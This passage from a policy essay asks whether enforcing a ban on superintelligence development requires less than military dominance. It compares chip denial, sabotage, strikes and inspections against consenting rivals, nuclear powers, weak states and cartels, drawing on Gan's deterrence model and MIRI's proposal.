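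Timing is another weakness. Pimpale says that sabotage can protect a lagging state only if it acts early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained sufficiently capable systems. Winter-Levy notes that a sudden improvement in how AI analyses intelligence could be almost invisible to other states. Both are discussing advances by a leading power, not secret data centres in particular, but their doubts apply at least as strongly to a project whose owner is trying to hide it.

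If a spy proved that a secret project existed but couldn't locate it, the enforcer could partly make up for this by threatening the rival's other assets, such as power stations or exports. Deterrence would then require good evidence of a violation but not the project's location. However, an attack on unrelated assets is dangerous because it looks much more like the start of a war than covert sabotage of a training run does.

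Sanctions are safer but weaker. According to Winter-Levy, states have had very mixed results using sanctions or cyber operations to coerce nuclear-armed opponents on important issues. Withholding chips is more promising because it slows the rival's work even if its government doesn't give in, as long as the enforcer and its allies control the supply.

### A rival that agrees

If the rival consents, enforcement requires a smaller lead over it than military dominance does, and may require none, because nobody has to overcome an army or survive retaliation. Inspectors only have to find cheating before it gives the cheater a decisive advantage.

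Gan models two countries with equal AI capability. In the main example, both can afford deterrence as long as they have at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance. They can therefore keep an agreement if a cheat would need to get about seven months ahead before its advantage became decisive, but the agreement would fail if two months were enough. Doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out the agreement from the start, while a verified commitment by both sides to do matching safety research would extend it from 18.9 months to 25.5.

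These figures depend on invented payoffs, but the condition is sensible. A consenting rival can still cheat, and MIRI's post includes a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go uncounted. If that many chips could quickly produce a decisive system, consent wouldn't be enough, and the enforcer would need a larger margin in AI as insurance. It still wouldn't need the ability to disarm anyone.

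### A nuclear power that refuses

Against an unwilling nuclear power, the answer depends on what the enforcer is trying to achieve.

| Aim | Margin compared with disarming the rival | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the project by withholding chips | Less | The rival can't make or smuggle enough of its own |
| Disrupt known sites by covert sabotage | Less | The rival doesn't treat sabotage as an act of war |
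| Bomb known sites | Less, or about equal | It is less if the rival won't risk nuclear war over a data centre |
| Force inspectors into any building | About equal | The rival sees the inspections as a threat to its survival |
| Make sure that no dangerous site remains | Equal or more | The enforcer needs both forced access and a nearly complete search |

It is therefore plausible that enforcement requires less than military dominance if the aim is delay. An enforcer with allies in the chip industry can slow a rival without winning a war, and its lead in AI models hardly matters. A delay of several years may be enough if it leads to an agreement or better defences.

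If the aim is to guarantee that no dangerous project survives, the claim probably fails. The enforcer must overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent and then find every significant project, so the search adds to the military task instead of replacing it. The requirement is again lower if the rival would back down under pressure, but an enforcer can't know that in advance, and a wrong guess could start a nuclear war.

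The comparison also depends on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an American AI lead probably wouldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could respond. It treats Russia as a more open question, because Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. That weakness would also make it easier to keep Russia from building advanced AI. Enforcement by denial is therefore most likely to need a smaller margin than dominance when the rival has a large nuclear arsenal but few chips.

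### Weak states and private groups

A weak state without nuclear weapons can't deter a strike in the same way. The United States already has the forces to bomb a data centre there, and probably to defeat the country's army, without any further lead in AI. Enforcement therefore needs far less margin than it would against a nuclear power. But it may still be harder than defeating the same state in battle, because the enforcer can have a stronger army and still not know which warehouse contains the chips. The margin it needs against such a state therefore depends on the difficulty of the search rather than the fighting.

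Small nuclear powers such as North Korea are an awkward exception. They have fewer weapons to find and depend more on other countries for food, fuel and technology, but even one surviving warhead could destroy a city. Withholding chips from them is better than coercing them, and they have little industry to make replacements.

Private groups can be difficult to defeat as well as to find. A reader of MIRI's post asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels have money and experience with unusual technology, and they have long survived government attacks. The reader also expected a ban to leave many useless chips on the market and many AI researchers willing to defect.

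MIRI replied that the chips would still be useful, because its agreement would let people keep running existing models on monitored hardware. Governments would treat smuggling much like the spread of other weapons of mass destruction. Few people know how to build frontier AI, and the post's guess is that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. A cartel would have to secretly recruit some of these people, then keep them working for years.

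While AI research depends on rare experts and large numbers of chips, enforcement doesn't require a large lead in AI. The enforcer needs police, customs officers and control of the supply chain. If a small group could obtain software that works as a capable AI researcher and run it on a few hundred chips, the enforcer might need much more capability to find the group than to defeat it in a fight.
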